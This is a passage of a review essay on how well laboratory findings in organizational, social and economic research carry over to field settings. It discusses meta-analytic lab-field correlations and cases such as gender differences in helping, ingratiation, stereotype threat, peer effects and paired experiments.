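Vanhove and Harms examined organizational researchers' strong preference for field research. They matched 203 laboratory and field effects on a wide range of work-related questions in what they call a second-order meta-analysis, which uses the averages from existing meta-analyses as its data.

Effects were considerably stronger in the laboratory, averaging r = .25 compared with .14 in the field. Vanhove and Harms had expected this, but Mitchell's results show little of this difference. The line he fitted to his I-O pairs (0.819 × laboratory effect + 0.02) predicts a field effect of about .22 for a laboratory effect of .25. An employer who adopted a practice because of a typical laboratory result would get nearly all of the expected benefit if Mitchell's line is right, but a little over half if Vanhove and Harms's averages are.

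The order of the effects was also less stable. The figure of .61 is a *rank-order correlation*, calculated by ranking the laboratory effects and the field effects separately from lowest to highest, then correlating the two sets of ranks. It does not reflect how far apart the effects are within each set.

Vanhove and Harms then looked for study features associated with better agreement. They grouped the predictors (the supposed causes) into psychological states such as mood, lasting traits such as conscientiousness, demographic characteristics such as age, and workplace characteristics. The results differed for the two kinds of agreement.

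| | Effects most similar in size | Effects most similar in rank order |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | Psychological states and traits | Psychological states and workplace characteristics |
| Outcomes | Attitudes | Attitudes and decisions |

Effect sizes were also most similar when the laboratory studies used correlational designs. The most likely reason is that researchers who measure people as they are capture roughly the natural range of differences between them. Experimenters can create a much stronger contrast than ordinary workplaces offer, such as total freedom against constant supervision, and so produce a bigger effect. That would explain the odd result that the effects of workplace characteristics rank in the same order in both settings but differ in size. If strong manipulations exaggerate all such effects by about the same factor, an employer could still learn from laboratory studies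 which change would help most, but not how much it would help.

The advantage of attitudes as an outcome also makes sense, because researchers can ask about job satisfaction with the same questionnaire anywhere but rarely measure behaviour the same way in both settings. *That Laboratory-Derived Findings Generalize to Work Teams* (Morgan, 2013) describes a 2011 study of teamwork that ran into this problem. Team leaders in real companies rated how their members behaved, while students in the laboratory answered questions about how they would probably behave. Several hypotheses held in both settings, but some hypotheses about behaviour held only in the laboratory. The 2011 study suggests that intentions may respond more readily than actions do. The laboratory findings could be correct about intentions and still mislead a manager who cares about what people do.

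### Why .61 and not .89?

Both studies cover research on work, so a reader would expect their correlations to be closer. Using a rank-order correlation instead of an ordinary one explains very little of the difference by itself. When two lists of effects both follow a bell curve, an ordinary correlation of .89 corresponds to a rank-order correlation of about .88. The choice of statistic matters only if a few extreme pairs raise the ordinary correlation, as they might in a collection with as many strong effects as Mitchell's.

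The selection of pairs probably matters more. Of the 72 laboratory effects in Mitchell's I-O group, 21 were above .40 in absolute size, which is a lot for this kind of research. Bosco, Aguinis and colleagues, in *Correlational Effect Size Benchmarks*, divided 147,328 correlations from two leading I-O journals into three equal groups and found that the boundaries were only about a third to a half of the values Cohen used to label effects small, medium and large. Mitchell's pairs therefore seem to include an unusual number of strong effects, and a wide range of effects raises the correlation between laboratory and field results, just as a narrow range lowered it for the gender pairs. Vanhove and Harms found weaker effects on average, which leaves less room for a wide range.

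Differences in coding may also have contributed. If Vanhove and Harms recorded more of their laboratory effects as positive than Mitchell did, that alone could have lowered their correlation, just as it lowers the 1999 correlation from .72 to .56. The definition of the subfield matters too. Mitchell's correlation falls from .89 to .82 when he defines I-O psychology more broadly.

These differences make it hard to treat either number as the true level of agreement in workplace research. The .61 is probably the better guide to a randomly chosen workplace finding, because it comes from many more workplace pairs and covers a wide range of questions. The .89 may be more accurate for the strong, much-studied relations common in I-O textbooks. Neither study supports the idea that workplace effects are generally as large in the field as in the laboratory.

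### Explanations for the agreement in I-O psychology

Even if the .89 correlation is too high, I-O psychology had far fewer reversals than social psychology in Mitchell's data, and effect size explains only a small part of the difference. Mitchell offered several possible reasons but could not test any of them.

One is that I-O psychologists distrust laboratories. Where colleagues and journal editors doubt the value of artificial studies, he argued, researchers have to anticipate the objection and design experiments whose results will hold outside the laboratory. In a field that trusts the laboratory, critics concentrate on whether the experiment shows cause and effect. The distrust is real. *The Neglected Science and Art of Quasi Experimentation* reports that many organizational scholars shy away from experiments, and repeats the old complaint that studying students in laboratories produces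 a "science of the sophomore". Colquitt (2008) found that laboratory studies made up about 5% of the articles in the *Academy of Management Journal* over a decade, but 22% in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, which concentrates on individuals and small groups.

Work psychologists had also long compared laboratory results with field results. Locke (1986), in *Generalizing from laboratory to field settings*, collected such comparisons from I-O psychology, organizational behaviour and human resource management. Locke and two co-authors summed up its message a year later, writing that research in both settings tended to produce similar findings. One contributor, John Campbell (not the Campbell who defined internal and external validity), thought the dispute was "a false issue" that scientists should have dropped long before. Locke replied that nobody could settle it by deduction. In his view,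 a laboratory does not need to copy a workplace in every respect but does need to contain its essential features, and researchers cannot necessarily know in advance which those are, so they have to compare results topic by topic.

Locke's approach is sensible, but it does not justify skipping the comparison for a new topic, although people have used his book to do so. In a 1987 review of team research, he and his co-authors assumed that laboratory findings would carry over to real teams, but warned that they had no evidence for this. Morgan searched 348 later articles on teams in five journals for such evidence. Only two articles reported data from both laboratories and workplaces, and neither compared the two settings statistically. Locke's book was among the four works that researchers cited most often to defend their laboratory samples, although it does not cover teams.

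Morgan also found six meta-analyses that compared laboratory and field results on teams. Two found no difference, three found some relations to be stronger in the field, such as those between team members' personalities and team performance, and one found consistently stronger effects in the laboratory. Most of these meta-analyses count student project groups as laboratory groups, even when the students worked together for months and received grades, so they partly compare students with employees. Still, these mixed results fit Vanhove and Harms's .61 better than Mitchell's .89, and they suggest that a sceptical culture doesn't guarantee agreement between laboratory and field results.

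Mitchell noticed that aggression research offers a small test of the same idea. It belongs to social psychology, but its laboratory studies have been criticized for decades, and its lab-field correlation (.63 or .68, depending on the classification) is higher than the .53 for social psychology overall. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small for a sample of 14 or 17 pairs.

In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell put more weight on how researchers build their experiments. I-O psychologists often aim for *mundane realism*, in which the laboratory task looks like the real one. To study hiring, they might ask participants to read application forms and choose a candidate. Social psychologists more often aim for *psychological realism*, in which the situation looks nothing like everyday life but should produce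 the same thoughts and feelings. For example, a rude experimenter may make a student as angry as an unfair boss would. Mitchell thinks the second approach risks leaving out something important, and he recommends more mundane realism.

Colquitt's view seems to have been closer to the opposite. According to *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, he held that laboratory studies generalize about as well as field studies if their situations are authentic enough to be psychologically realistic. The same paper notes that researchers on job interviews still doubt their laboratory studies because the stakes are so high in a real interview.

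Deciding between these views would require rating the realism of individual experiments and testing which kind of realism predicts agreement between laboratory and field results. Mitchell's data don't allow this test. Only four of his meta-analyses included two kinds of laboratory study (the one on alcohol, for example, included studies in a bar lab), and using the second kind instead of the first changes the overall correlation only from .71 to .70. The leadership results are also slight evidence against the idea that I-O psychologists' customs explain the difference.

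Work may simply be an easier subject to study in the laboratory. Mitchell considered this unlikely because both subfields study behaviour in complicated social settings, but that seems too hasty. Vanhove and Harms found that agreement depends on the type of predictor and outcome even within workplace research, so two subfields with different mixtures of these could easily differ in overall agreement. An ability test score means much the same in a laboratory as in a factory, but flattery from a stranger may be quite different from flattery from a colleague. Mitchell's own table also supports this explanation, because personality psychology comes close to I-O psychology in agreement despite having no special distrust of laboratories.

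His remaining suggestion is that I-O psychologists benefit from earlier work in basic subfields, where researchers try out many ideas, most of which lead nowhere. Applied psychologists can then concentrate on the effects that have proved robust. If so, the high correlation reflects their choice of findings more than their methods, and copying those methods in social psychology would do little to reduce reversals there. This explanation is consistent with the unusual number of strong effects among the I-O pairs, but it accounts for little of the difference in reversal rates, since a similar mix of effect sizes would have lowered social psychology's rate by only about five percentage points. It could account for more if robust effects are also more consistent than others of the same size.

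The available evidence best supports the explanations based on subject matter and choice of findings. Vanhove and Harms's comparison bears on the first, and the distribution of effect sizes bears on the second. The explanations based on distrust and mundane realism are plausible but so far have little evidence, apart from the aggression results, which give some support to distrust.

### Comparisons since 2015

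Nobody appears to have published another comparison across many topics since Vanhove and Harms, although a limited search could have missed one. Later researchers have compared settings within a single area. *Leaders in the Lab* (2023) matched 439 effects from 265 leadership studies by predictor and type of outcome, and found that the great majority of relations did not differ significantly between laboratory and field. This is limited evidence of agreement, because comparisons between small numbers of studies often miss real differences. In some cases, a significant difference between settings appeared once the researchers accounted for *endogeneity*, the risk that an unmeasured factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. This suggests that differences in study design can hide differences between settings as well as create them.

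*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* compared a controlled study with a naturalistic one on 40 associations between personality traits and features of situations, such as whether a situation involves duty or conflict. The effects were small, averaging about .09 in both studies, but they correlated at .89 between the two studies. Small effects can evidently agree closely when researchers examine the same traits and features in both settings. However, several associations reversed direction, mostly those involving duty and mating, and the researchers traced this to the particular situations that participants encountered in the laboratory.

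## Reviews of single topics: when an effect reverses outside the laboratory

The meta-analyses that supplied the lab-field pairs can help explain why a particular effect changed outside the laboratory, which a correlation across hundreds of pairs cannot do. Reviewers often compare studies on several features besides the setting, such as the danger involved or whether other people were watching. Gender differences in helping, the rewards of flattery and men's advantage in becoming leaders all reversed or nearly vanished outside the laboratory. Other effects kept their direction, although their laboratory tasks look just as artificial.

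### Gender and helping

Women helped slightly more than men in laboratory studies (d = −0.18), but men helped more than women in field studies (d = 0.27). Positive values mean that men helped more. Both figures come from *Gender and Helping Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 172 studies by Eagly and Crowley (1986).

Most of the research on helping concerned short encounters with strangers. In a laboratory, a participant might hear someone fall in the next room, or another student might ask for help with a dull task. On a street, someone might drop a pile of papers or stand beside a car with a flat tyre. The person in need is usually a stranger in both settings, so the reversal is not simply a difference in how people treat strangers and friends.

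Eagly and Crowley argued that the male gender role encourages heroic and chivalrous help, while the female role encourages nurturing and care. Helping with a flat tyre on a busy road fits the male role in this sense, unlike helping with a dull task. Men helped more than women by a larger margin when women considered the help more dangerous than men did, when an audience was present, and when other people were available to help. These conditions are usually more common on a street than in a laboratory, where the participant is often alone and safe. Later reviews describe a similar pattern. LibreTexts' *Gender Differences In Helping* notes that men are more likely to help when the task needs physical strength, and *Beyond the Damsel in Distress* (2015) reports that the sexes differ mainly when a situation involves central parts of a gender role.

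If the kind of help matters this much, the average can reverse without anyone behaving differently in the field. Suppose that men lead by d = 0.60 whenever helping is risky or public, that women lead by 0.20 whenever it is neither, and that both figures are the same everywhere. If p is the share of studies with risky or public help, then

average d = 0.60p − 0.20(1 − p) = 0.80p − 0.20

In this invented example, the sign of the average effect depends on the share of studies that involve risky or public help. The average is −0.18 in the laboratory, where almost none do (p = .025), and 0.27 in the field, where a little over half do (p = .59).

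The real reversal may not have arisen entirely in this way. Eagly and Crowley could predict the sex differences from attributes of the studies and of the help involved, so these attributes matter. But to show that they account for the whole reversal, one would have to compare laboratory and field studies of equally dangerous and equally public help, and find the same sex difference in both settings.

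The field figure also describes a narrow part of everyday life. Of its 83 samples, 36 come from university campuses, and few studies of either kind cover long, close relationships, where women do most of the helping that their role prescribes. In a survey of volunteering that LibreTexts describes, 46% of women and 42% of men volunteered, a difference that was not significant and corresponds to a d of less than 0.1 in favour of women. So if researchers had collected their field data in homes and charities instead of on streets, the field result might well have had the same sign as the laboratory result.

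### Ingratiation and evaluations

People who flatter others, agree with them or do them favours in order to be liked received better evaluations in the laboratory (d = 0.38) and very slightly worse ones in the field (−0.07). In a typical experiment, a stranger praises the participant or agrees with them, and the participant then rates the stranger. In a workplace, the rater may be a manager who has known the flatterer for years and controls their pay.

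Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, compared studies of ingratiation on six features and found that its effect varied with each one: the tactic, how transparent it was, whether the target was a superior, an equal or a subordinate, whether the rater was the target or an onlooker, the rater's gender, and the setting.

The tactics differ widely in how well they work. According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online summary of research on influence at work, Gordon's 69 studies gave an average d of 0.31 for flattery, 0.23 for agreeing with someone's opinions and 0.05 for doing favours. Among forms of self-presentation, the effect was 0.77 for modesty and −0.17 for self-promotion. An office where people mostly boast would therefore produce a lower average effect than a laboratory where the experimenter tells participants to compliment others,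 even if every tactic worked equally well in both places.

Obvious motives and onlookers could also help explain the change. An employee who praises a manager has a clear motive, and the manager and colleagues have had time to notice whether the employee praises anyone else. In Fortune (2016), researchers who study ingratiation write that people who see a co-worker flattering a supervisor tend to like that co-worker less. A laboratory study with one flatterer and one target may have no onlookers who could react this way.

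Some evidence suggests that transparency explains the reversal. A reader commenting on *Political Skills which Increase Income* points out that in Gordon's tables, the setting no longer significantly predicts the effect once the analysis controls for transparency. If transparency is the explanation, flattery may fail at work largely because people see through it, and it should also fail in a laboratory where the motive is plain. However, there were only 15 field samples, and workplace studies probably also tend to be the ones with transparent flattery, so the setting could lose significance and still have an effect of its own.

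The article suggests that laboratory effects are larger because experiments are better controlled. Better control can make an effect larger, but it cannot turn a negative effect into a positive one.

The negative field effect is also uncertain. The same article describes a 2003 review by Higgins and colleagues of 23 studies on influence tactics and career success, in which ingratiation correlated with success at r = .23. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.47, which is larger than the laboratory effect. Success may partly cause ingratiation, because people whose careers go well have more reason to be pleasant to their bosses. Still, Gordon's field average of −0.07 is too weak a basis for telling employees that flattery backfires at work, and it may reflect the particular studies available in 1996 more than workplaces in general.

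### Gender and leader emergence

Studies of leader emergence observe groups with no appointed leader and record whom the members come to treat as the leader. Eagly and Karau (1991), in *Gender and the Emergence of Leaders*, found that men emerged as leaders more often than women, with a d of 0.45 in the laboratory and 0.10 in natural settings.

The effect nearly disappears in natural settings, but it doesn't reverse. The confidence interval there runs from 0.02 to 0.17, so a small male advantage probably remains. If leadership scores follow a bell curve, a group would treat a randomly chosen man as more of a leader than a randomly chosen woman about 62% of the time with a d of 0.45, and about 53% of the time with a d of 0.10.

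A laboratory group usually consists of strangers who work on one task for about an hour. They know little about each other except what they can see and hear, so expectations about men and women strongly influence who takes charge. Members of a group that meets for months can find out who is good at organizing the work. Eagly and Karau's comparisons support this explanation, because men were especially likely to emerge as leaders in short-lived groups and on tasks that did not need complicated social interaction. Women emerged slightly more often than men as social leaders, the people who keep a group on good terms.

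Length of contact is therefore a plausible cause of the change, but it is hard to separate from the setting, because natural groups nearly always last longer than laboratory groups and also tend to have more varied tasks and members who care about the result. An experimenter could test the effect of time by keeping some laboratory groups together for several weeks. If men's advantage faded in those groups too, practitioners would have reason to be more wary of results from first meetings, in any setting, than of laboratory results in general.

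### Effects that kept their direction

Research on goal difficulty compares how much people get done when given a hard target or an easy one. Laboratory participants might list uses for an object or solve sums against the clock, while employees in the field do their ordinary jobs. The figures in the 1999 table, a d of 0.62 in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field, come from Mento, Steel and Karren (1987). In another meta-analysis, the effect of a specific target compared with a vague one falls by a similar amount, from 0.57 in the laboratory to 0.43 in the field.

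The tasks have little in common, but a hard target can make a person try harder at any of them, without anyone else having to interpret or approve of the target. The smaller field effect is not surprising either, because an employee has other duties and other people's demands to meet, while a participant with a sheet of sums has nothing else to do.

In the meta-analysis by Karau and Williams (1993), social loafing shrank more, from an effect of 0.47 in the laboratory to 0.25 in the field. In a classic laboratory task, people shout or clap as loudly as they can, alone or with others, when nobody can tell who contributed what. Karau and Williams also found that loafing depends strongly on whether anyone can evaluate each person's contribution and on how meaningful the task is. Colleagues can often see who is slacking, and most jobs mean more to people than a task like clapping. The conditions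 that allow loafing are therefore weaker in the field but still present, which is consistent with a smaller effect there.

The laboratory and field studies of anonymity and aggression look even less alike. In a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, some women wore large laboratory coats and hoods and nobody used their names, while others wore name tags. The hooded women gave another person longer electric shocks. The field evidence that Anderson and Bushman collected in 1997 includes

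- 60 newspaper reports of lynchings, in which atrocities increased as the mob grew relative to the number of victims
- 21 cases in which a crowd watched someone threatening to jump from a height, where larger crowds were more likely to urge the person to jump, and baiting was more common at night
- police patrols, which met with more conflict when six or more bystanders were present
- drivers of convertibles and similar cars, who honked more at a stalled car when their tops were up

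The effect was d = 0.47 in the field and 0.57 in the laboratory, and the difference was not significant. (The 1999 table gives 0.44 for the field, from one fewer estimate.) Agreement across such different situations is impressive, but the field studies do not isolate anonymity very well. A large crowd may also spread excitement or include more people who were already violent, and convertible drivers who put the top down may be calmer than those who keep it up. Part of the agreement could be coincidence, if some other feature of crowds has an effect of about the same size.

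### Aggression research as a whole

Anderson and Bushman used anonymity as one of eight variables to test laboratory research on aggression. They listed 15 variables that they believed were related to aggression in everyday life and then checked whether the same relations appeared in laboratory studies, rather than starting with laboratory findings and looking for them in the field. They had to drop seven of the 15, most because there were too few laboratory or field studies and one because researchers defined it in too many ways.

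This procedure is a good way to test whether laboratory experiments miss variables that matter elsewhere, but it is a poor measure of how often laboratory findings fail in the field, because the list excludes any variable that affects aggression only in the laboratory.

Only five of the eight variables have average effect sizes for both settings: sex, trait aggressiveness, Type A personality, violent media and anonymity. All five effects point the same way in both, although the sex difference in verbal aggression is close to zero. The field evidence on provocation is mostly crime statistics and police reports. Arguments led to 73% of the American murders in 1993 that had known circumstances and were not part of another felony. For alcohol, studies suggest that about half of violent attackers were drunk. These figures fit the laboratory results, but they do not show how many people argue or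 drink without hurting anyone. In a meta-analysis of provocation, Bettencourt and Miller (1996) found no field experiments with an unprovoked control group.

Anderson and Bushman expected the effect of violent media to be smaller in the field because laboratory studies control other influences better, use more concentrated violence, and measure aggression sooner afterwards. In one experiment, students watched 15 minutes of a violent or non-violent film and then played a game in which they could blast an opponent with noise. A television viewer sees violence mixed with other material, and hours or days may pass before anyone provokes him. The effect was about half as large in the field. Predicting the difference is better than explaining it afterwards, but this prediction was not blind, because the media figures came from a review published three years earlier.

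They chose heat because its laboratory and field results, unlike the others, did not match. Violent crime is more common in hotter periods and hotter regions, and baseball pitchers hit more batters with the ball in hot games, even after accounting for pitching accuracy. In the laboratory, the average effect of heat was close to zero.

They suggested several causes. Heat probably works by making a doubtful remark or gesture seem hostile, but in most experiments on heat the provocation is either clear or absent. The usual laboratory measure also gives people a reason to plan their aggression, whereas an angry outburst on a hot evening is unplanned. In the reaction-time game, players who receive strong shocks may send strong ones back to make the opponent stop, and this strategy can hide a weak effect of temperature.

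Craig Anderson and three colleagues then changed the game to test these ideas. Aggression rose in uncomfortable heat and in uncomfortable cold, which few people outside the laboratory have to endure for long because they can put on a coat. But it rose only when the provocation was ambiguous, the opponent could not retaliate and the participant could not leave. Even then, the increase appeared only in the first round, which the researchers had expected to be the best measure of an outburst.

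This is better evidence than a comparison of existing studies, because the researchers altered the suspected causes themselves and recovered something like the field result. But the long list of conditions is a reason for caution. Hot weather is associated with violence across whole cities and decades, so it is a little odd that the laboratory effect depends on so many conditions.

### Stereotype threat and the resemblance to real tests

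*Unjustified Generalization* (Inbar, 2020) discusses effects that appear only under carefully chosen conditions. Experimenters control what participants see and do, so a skilled and persistent experimenter can usually find some arrangement in which a plausible effect appears. Such an experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how much it contributes to what happens outside the laboratory.

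His main example is *stereotype threat*, the idea that people from a negatively stereotyped group score below their true ability because they are anxious about confirming the stereotype. In a typical experiment, women take a difficult mathematics test after hearing either that men and women score differently on it or that they do not. Researchers have run hundreds of such laboratory studies. In a 2015 brief to the United States Supreme Court, leading researchers on stereotype threat argued that test scores and grades often underestimate the academic ability of some minority groups.

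Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) sorted studies by whether their features would be likely in *operational* testing, meaning tests that decide matters such as university admission or employment, whereas other reviewers simply compared laboratory with field. Inbar reports that the effect appeared smaller the more closely the studies resembled such tests.

Sorting studies by how closely they resemble the setting of interest is more informative than dividing them into laboratory and field, because it considers the specific features that make a laboratory different. An admissions test gives people a strong reason to do their best, and it does not begin with a statement that women usually do worse. If stereotype threat depends on a blunt reminder or on low stakes, it should fade as these features disappear, both in laboratories and in real exams. But the studies also differed in other ways, so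 the comparison cannot establish which feature is responsible.

Evidence from actual tests points in the same direction. Some test forms ask for demographic information before the first question, which might remind people of a stereotype. The theory predicts that moving this request to the end of the test would narrow the gap between groups, but Stricker and Ward (2004) found that it did not. Danaher and Crandall (2008) reanalysed the results and reached a conclusion more favourable to the theory, which Inbar dismisses as selective. Stricker and Ward also tested only a mild reminder. People who already know about the stereotype may feel threatened wherever the request appears, in which case moving it would not help them.

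A second method avoids this problem. If stereotype threat pushes minority students' test scores below their ability, those students should later do better than their scores predict. Cullen, Hardison and Sackett (2004) looked for this pattern in university grades and job performance and did not find it. This is evidence against a large effect confined to the test. It is weaker evidence against stereotype threat in general, because threat could also lower later performance, and the scores would then still predict it accurately.

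Inbar thinks the order of research was part of the problem, because hundreds of successful experiments had made researchers so sure of the effect that they explained away the field results. He also suspects that the effect's political appeal made them less careful. The evidence on test scores does not depend on whether he is right about their motives. He advises researchers who want to explain a real situation to start by measuring it, which would have been slower in this case but would have exposed the weak field evidence earlier.

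### What separates the effects that held from those that changed

The distinction between effects on what a person does and effects on how others judge that person only partly explains which effects reversed. Goals, loafing and anonymity concern a person's own effort or restraint, and these effects kept their direction. Ingratiation and leader emergence depend on other people's opinions, which change as they learn more, and these effects reversed or almost disappeared. But helping is also something a person does, and it reversed. Recognizing an item on a test doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion, yet the effect of test expectations on recognition reversed in the 1999 table. Heat and stereotype threat also act on the person whose behaviour researchers measure, and neither effect carried over smoothly to the field.

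More of the cases fit the explanation that an average effect can reverse in the field when ordinary circumstances can change the effect's direction. Men help more than women in some emergencies and less in some quiet, private situations. Praise can please a target who believes it and annoy a colleague who overhears it. Men have an advantage as leaders on simple tasks in new groups, but women have a slight advantage in keeping the group on good terms. For effects like these, moving from the laboratory to the field changes the mixture of circumstances and can change the sign of the average. But a hard, reachable goal seldom makes people work less, and being unidentifiable in a group seldom makes them work more, so changing the mixture mostly makes these effects stronger or weaker. The results for stereotype threat also look more like shrinkage than reversal, as expected if little in a real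 test would turn the threat into an advantage.

This is an untested interpretation of a few cases whose results were already known, and a laboratory and a street differ in enough ways to explain almost any result. Heat is also hard to fit into the distinction, since one theory holds that it increases aggression in mildly unpleasant situations and reduces it in very unpleasant ones, but the laboratory evidence for that reversal is weak.

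A proper test would use new laboratory effects and coders who had not seen the field results. The coders would mark each effect whose direction changes between laboratory studies, for example depending on whether an audience is present or whether the participants know each other. If the distinction is useful, the marked effects should reverse in the field more often than unmarked effects of the same size. Matching on size matters because small effects reverse more easily, and an effect that averages two opposing tendencies will often be small.

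## Experiments run in pairs, and people measured in both settings

The reviews of helping, flattery and leadership compared studies that different researchers had designed for different purposes, so the participants, tasks and measures changed along with the setting. Some researchers instead plan a laboratory and a field experiment as a pair. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, collected such pairs from the social sciences and found a lab-field correlation of .73, almost the same as in the comparisons across many topics. Studies that measured the same people in both settings have had much less encouraging results.

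### Twelve deliberate pairs

A deliberate pair is stronger evidence than two averages of unrelated studies because both experiments are designed to test the same idea, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether two collections of studies concern the same relation. Both experiments can also be randomized, which was impossible for most of the 1999 pairs, and this prevents a hidden cause from producing the same misleading result in both settings. But each half of a pair is a single study, often a small one, so its peculiarities are not averaged out.

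Coppock and Green began with about 80 papers that mentioned a comparison between laboratory and field. They kept a study only if its authors had run both experiments or had named a specific counterpart to their own. They dropped studies that took a laboratory game to people outside a university, and studies that measured only how people behave (how much they give away, for example) without testing what changes the behaviour. Twelve pairs remained, including studies of

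- how wages and monitoring affect bribe-taking, among Canadian students in the laboratory and temporary workers in Burkina Faso in the field
- how competition affects male and female performance, measured by computer mazes in the laboratory and running speed on a playground
- how splitting the bill affects what people order, with tokens in the laboratory and meals in the field
- how competition between groups affects effort, measured by contributions of money in the laboratory and kilos of oranges picked in the field.

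Some studies tested several treatments, so the 12 pairs of studies supplied 21 pairs of effects. Coppock and Green expressed each effect as a version of d based on the control group's standard deviation. The .73 is a rank-order correlation, and the ordinary correlation is .64.

The result depends partly on how one counts a study of newspapers by Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, which measured 17 outcomes covering political knowledge and attitudes. Coppock and Green used only one of the 17, the one that gave the middle value for the overall correlation. Other choices gave correlations between .70 and .76, but including all 17 lowers the correlation to .56. Coppock and Green thought including them all would give one study too much weight, which is a reasonable concern because it would supply 17 of 37 effects. But this was the only study that tried to recruit people from the same population for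 both experiments, so it's a little awkward that the correlation is higher when most of its results are left out.

Coppock and Green also recalculated the correlation after removing or duplicating every possible set of one to ten effects, or a large random sample of sets where there were too many. The middle half of the resulting correlations stayed between about .6 and .8. When they removed ten effects, the most extreme correlations ranged from below zero to 1, but few combinations produced such extreme values. So the agreement does not depend on one or two unusual pairs.

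Random error probably hides some of the agreement, because the typical experiment had only about 40 people in each condition. Coppock and Green estimated the *reliability* of the effects, roughly the share of their variation that is not noise, as .78 in the laboratory and .82 in the field. The corrected correlation is

0.64 / √(0.78 × 0.82) = 0.80

The corrected figure estimates how well the true effects agree. But someone who has run one small laboratory experiment doesn't know the true effect, so the uncorrected figure is a better guide to how well that experiment will predict the field.

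### What unreported pairs can do to the correlation

Removing effects at random does not show what would happen if the missing studies differed from the published ones. Coppock and Green illustrate the problem with 16 invented experiments involving two kinds of people (A and B), two versions of a treatment (T1 and T2), two outcomes (money and effort) and two settings. Each row of the table pairs a laboratory experiment with a field experiment that differs only in setting.

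| Pair | Subjects | Treatment | Outcome | Laboratory effect | Field effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | T1 | money | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | T1 | effort | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | A | T2 | money | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | A | T2 | effort | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | B | T1 | money | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| 6 | B | T1 | effort | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | B | T2 | money | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | B | T2 | effort | −2.0 | 2.0 |

The lab-field correlation across all eight pairs is only .14. If pairs 1 and 5 go unreported, it rises to .76, about what Coppock and Green found in the real literature.

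The correlation would also be .76 if nobody hid a disappointing result but researchers never tried the first version of the treatment with money as the outcome, since only pairs 1 and 5 combine the two. The other measures of agreement hardly improve without these pairs. The laboratory and field effects still differ by 2.5 on average, and the share of sign reversals falls only from three in eight to two in six. (These last figures are recalculated from the table.) A reader who saw only the correlation would think that laboratory effects had become good predictors of field effects, although the average difference between them had not changed.

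The table also shows how two experiments can agree by accident. Suppose one team runs the laboratory experiment from pair 1 and another runs the field experiment from pair 8. Both find an effect of 2.0, but the experiments differ in subjects, treatment and outcome as well as setting. If the second team had run its own experiment in a laboratory, it would have found −2.0. The agreement in pair 3, where only the setting differs, is much better evidence that a laboratory effect holds in the field.

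Coppock and Green found no study that varied one feature of the design while holding the others constant. Every team reported a pair of experiments that differed in several ways and argued that the differences were minor. Seven of the 12 laboratory experiments used undergraduates, and six presented an abstract version of the real situation. The agreement between the results is impressive given these differences, but nobody can tell from these studies which differences matter. The .73 might be too high if journal editors prefer to publish clear agreement, or too low if they prefer striking failures.

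### Peer effects on output

In *Peer effects on worker output in the laboratory generalize to the field*, Herbst and Mas (2015) checked whether laboratory and field effects agree in size. They measured how much a worker's output changes when a co-worker becomes more productive, using common units to compare 11 laboratory studies with 23 field studies, whose subjects included fruit pickers, supermarket cashiers, doctors and scientists. The studies were not deliberately paired, but the close match between their questions partly makes up for this.

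The average effect was 0.12, so when a co-worker's output rises by 10%, a worker's own output rises by about 1.2%. The effect was 0.15 in the laboratory and 0.11 in the field, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adjusting for pay, the kind of work and whether the study had been published reduced the gap to 0.03. The agreement in size was a surprise, because even some defenders of laboratory experiments had argued that only the direction of an effect carries over to the field.

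The conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect also looked similar in the laboratory and the field, although the estimates of the differences between settings were imprecise. Workers responded more to a productive colleague when their pay depended partly on the group's output, and less when one worker's output could fully replace another's.

The similarity in average size is also uncertain. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.17 for the laboratory effect minus the field effect, so the laboratory effect could be more than twice the field effect or noticeably smaller.

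The true effects also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is larger than the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, about 23% of them are negative, and two studies picked at random would have opposite signs about 35% of the time, even if both came from the same setting. These percentages are probably too high, because only one of the 34 studies found a significantly negative effect. Still, a reversal between one laboratory study and one field study is weak evidence that the setting caused it.

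In one deliberate pair on this topic, the field and laboratory results differed. In a well-known field study, Mas and Moretti found that employees worked harder when a productive colleague could see them, but not when the colleague could not. Van Veldhuizen, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans found no such effect in a laboratory version, even though participants knew how productive the others were and had plenty of room to change their own effort. The laboratory version may have left out something important about being watched by a colleague one will see again tomorrow, or the original result may have had another cause, and one pair of studies is not enough to tell which.

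The economists Gary Charness and Ernst Fehr attributed the overall agreement to careful design. According to *Study shows economic studies done in lab offer similar results* (2015), they pointed out that experimenters can add incentives, recruit non-students, and compare their participants with workers who are also being observed. If they are right, the result applies more to well-designed laboratory studies of work than to laboratory studies in general.

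### Why a treatment can work only in an experiment

Political science has a clearer case of results differing between settings. In a 2019 study by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, voters punished corrupt politicians in a survey experiment but did not punish their own mayor when they received the same information about him or her. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2025) offers an explanation based on attention. Fu and Li study surveys in which people choose between hypothetical candidates described by a few attributes, such as age, gender and experience, that the researchers vary at random.

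In their model, a person's evaluation of a candidate is a weighted sum:

V = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₖuₖ

Each u is the person's opinion of one attribute, each α is the weight that attribute receives, and the weights add up to 1. When a survey lists only a few attributes, each gets a large weight. Suppose learning of corruption lowers a voter's opinion on that attribute by 6 points. If the voter weights all attributes equally, the overall evaluation falls by 2 points when the voter considers three attributes, but by only 0.5 when the voter considers twelve in a real election, which may be too little to change a vote.

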